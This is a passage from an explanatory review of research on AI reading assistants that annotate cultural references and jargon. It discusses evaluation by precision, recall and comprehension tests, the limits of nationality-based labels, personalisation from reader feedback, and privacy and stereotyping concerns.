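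Asking people whether they feel helped is not a good way to measure whether a text helped them. Readers of the simplified literature and philosophy texts became significantly more confident, but the study reports no clear gain in their correct answers.

*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) studied something closer to cultural reading help, with less encouraging results. It tested several ways of helping non-native English speakers with new slang. None of them, including AI explanations and a dictionary, significantly improved the learners' comprehension, although the AI explanations did help them write messages that native speakers found easier to understand.

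Comprehension tests are also imprecise for comparing groups. The 95% interval for the gain in Guidroz and colleagues' study ran from 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points. If researchers repeated the study in two countries, they could reliably detect a difference in benefit only if it were at least about 5 points, which is more than the average benefit itself. The original study doesn't allow this comparison because it excluded people who didn't use English as their primary language.

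Testers therefore need precision and recall to improve an assistant and find its weak spots, and a comprehension test before they claim that it helps readers. The wedding experiment offers a good design for that test. Readers from each country would read texts from both countries, with and without notes, and answer questions about references that people tend to misread without noticing.

### The limit on any group-level assistant

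Suppose an assistant knows exactly what share of Mexican readers need a note on each reference in a review, but nothing else about the person using it. The review contains 20 references. Four each puzzle 75% of Mexican readers, and the other 16 each puzzle 20%, so the average reader needs 6.2 notes.

- If the assistant explains only the four hardest references, its precision for an individual averages 0.75, but it misses about half of what the reader needs (recall 0.48).
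- If it explains all 20, it misses nothing, but 69% of the notes are needless (precision 0.31).

More knowledge about Mexico can't improve either result. The assistant needs to know which of the 16 less common difficulties this particular reader has.

This limit probably matters in practice, because people from the same country agreed only slightly more than they would by chance about which cultural spans were difficult. Saha and colleagues describe understandability as "individual-specific".

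Even people in the same profession vary a lot in which terms they know. In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2023), 11 computer scientists rated their familiarity with 956 terms from other fields. All 11 agreed on whether they knew a term in only 19% of cases. Their ratings were mostly accurate. When they were asked to define some of the terms without looking them up, their answers matched their ratings 81% of the time.

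### Do models agree with readers or with each other?

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied a similar limit using 2,523 sets of reader highlights on 120 web pages. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences on each page by importance, kept the top 20%, and compared them with equally large sets of sentences that readers had highlighted.

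People and models both favour certain positions and lengths, so some overlap would happen anyway. The researchers subtracted it:

excess agreement = (sentences in common − sentences expected in common) / sentences each party chose

To find the expected number, they repeatedly swapped each chosen sentence for others of similar length and position.

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
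| Typical pair of models | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a reader | 0.047 |
| Consensus of six readers and another reader | 0.056 |

On a typical page of 70 sentences, each reader and each model chose 14. Two readers had about 4.1 choices in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. None of the models, including four newer ones that the researchers tested later, agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other.

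The last row of the table matters most for a group-level assistant. Even the consensus of six people predicted another person's highlights only slightly better than a single reader did, though this comes from just 15 pages.

These readers marked what interested them, not what confused them. Confusion may be easier to predict, since people who never watch baseball will tend to struggle with the same terms. The study therefore doesn't set a limit for reading assistants, but its method could if researchers instead asked readers to mark what they don't understand.

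The comparison also favoured the models because it used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both the same way halved the gap, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 still agreed with each other more than two readers did. Both authors work for Glasp, whose platform supplied the highlights. They disclose this and report several failed predictions, which makes the result more credible.

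### When a group label works well

A group label is more useful when everyone in the group shares the cause of a difficulty. A Spanish speaker can recognise the English word "hospital" because Spanish has the same word, but a Chinese speaker doesn't have that help. The system in *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) therefore predicts the difficulty of English words separately for Spanish, German and Chinese speakers, using clues such as how common a word is and how much it resembles its translation.

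*Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) explains that the competition's organisers measured a word's difficulty by how often learners got it right in a test. This is a better measure than readers' opinions, and a similar test for cultural references would identify readers who think they understand "the dozens" but don't.

Nationality predicts a reader's cultural knowledge less reliably than native language predicts their vocabulary. Nearly all Spanish speakers know the Spanish word for hospital, but many Indians have read Hemingway and many have not.

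### Starting from the group and learning from the person

Some of the researchers behind the Goodreads study have built an assistant that uses the reader's group only as a starting point (*Culturally Yours*, MBZUAI, 2025). The user enters some demographic information and the address of a web page, and GPT-4o highlights passages that may be unfamiliar. The user can then remove highlights, add new ones or change a passage's level of familiarity, and the system adapts.

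The developers compared three ways of learning from these corrections. "Free learning" uses the corrections without interpreting them. "Constrained learning" uses them to update the system's estimate of how familiar the user is with broader areas of culture. A third method combines the two. Thirteen people from eight countries tried all three on articles about American elections and Emirati food. Constrained learning performed best, and most users felt the tool became more personal. But the test was small and measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show that they understood the articles better.

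A simple formula shows how a group label can lose influence as the assistant learns:

estimate = (*m* × group share + notes wanted) / (*m* + notes shown)

Here *m* is the number of observations that the group label counts for. Suppose 30% of Indian readers need baseball terms explained, *m* is 5, and the assistant shows a note when it estimates more than a 20% chance that the reader needs it. A new Indian reader will get notes on baseball. If they reject the first three, the estimate falls to 19% and the notes stop.

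Such corrections are better at removing needless notes than at revealing missing ones. A reader can easily dismiss a note on "home run", but won't know to ask for one on a phrase they have unknowingly misread. An assistant that learns only from corrections may therefore show fewer notes without becoming more helpful, unless it sometimes checks what the reader has understood.

### Asking the reader

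An assistant could also ask about the reader's background before deciding what to explain. One question about whether they follow baseball might settle which of a dozen possible notes they need. Saha and colleagues argue in their position paper on meta-cultural competence that to do this well, a system must recognise that people differ on a subject, and must explain what it doesn't know and find out with as few questions as possible.

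They tested only the first ability, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the other third. Until someone names a country, a model's prediction of the side should therefore be uncertain, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Once someone names Kenya, the entropy should fall to nearly zero.

The researchers put 25 questions of this type to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with and without the names of five countries. Naming a country should have made the model more certain, but it did so for only 24% of the questions with Iran and 48% with India or the USA. This is a poor result, but such a small, old model tells us little about current ones. The paper leaves open how to test whether a system asks good questions.

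Too many questions would be as annoying as too many notes. Asking is most useful when the answer affects many later notes, or when a misunderstanding would cause serious problems.

### Predicting difficulty for each reader

The best evidence for personalisation comes from research on scientific jargon. In *Explain Less, Understand More*, Wu, Wang and Guo (2025) used ratings from the 11 computer scientists to train small models that predict which terms a person doesn't know.

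| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own ratings | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A tenth of those ratings, plus the reader's publications | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The reader's publications only | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Other readers' ratings | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| None (GPT-4 with five of the reader's publications) | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Training on the reader's own ratings raised both precision and recall compared with training on other people's. A tenth of the ratings, about 60 per person, was almost enough when the model also had the reader's publications. Few people who read book reviews have published papers, but a list of books they have read might work instead.

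Whether GPT-4 or the personalised model does better depends on how much a missed term matters. GPT-4 flagged about two terms for every one the reader didn't know, so it missed almost nothing. On F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision, it would beat the personalised model by 0.81 to 0.78. Personalisation is therefore most valuable to readers who mind unnecessary notes.

In the earlier study, Guo and colleagues still found that group data (a researcher's field and subfield) improved predictions, and suggested that such data could sometimes replace individual ratings. Wu and colleagues found that profiles helped when a model had few ratings to learn from, but added nothing once it had many of the reader's own ratings. Both studies gave the models a list of terms to judge, which is easier than finding difficult phrases in a review.

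### Privacy and stereotyping

A record of everything a person doesn't understand could embarrass them or reveal their education and background. Guo and colleagues recommend storing personal data on the reader's device and letting them view or delete it. Wu and colleagues add that systems should ask for consent and keep as little data as possible.

Storing the profile locally offers limited protection if the assistant sends it to a company's server with every page. But the personalised jargon models had only eight billion parameters and were compressed so that they can run on a good laptop, so the profile may never need to leave the laptop.

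Another objection is that a group label builds a stereotype into the assistant. Users' corrections reduce the problem over time, but new users still get notes chosen for their nationality, and people who rarely correct anything may keep getting them. Wu and colleagues advise against treating an inferred profile as authoritative about what someone knows. Developers could also let users skip the demographic questions and list subjects they know well instead.

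However, models still make assumptions about readers when the label is removed. Without a country in the prompt, most of the models Luther and Brown tested answered more like Americans, so an assistant that knows nothing about its reader may treat an Indian reader as American and leave "home run" unexplained.
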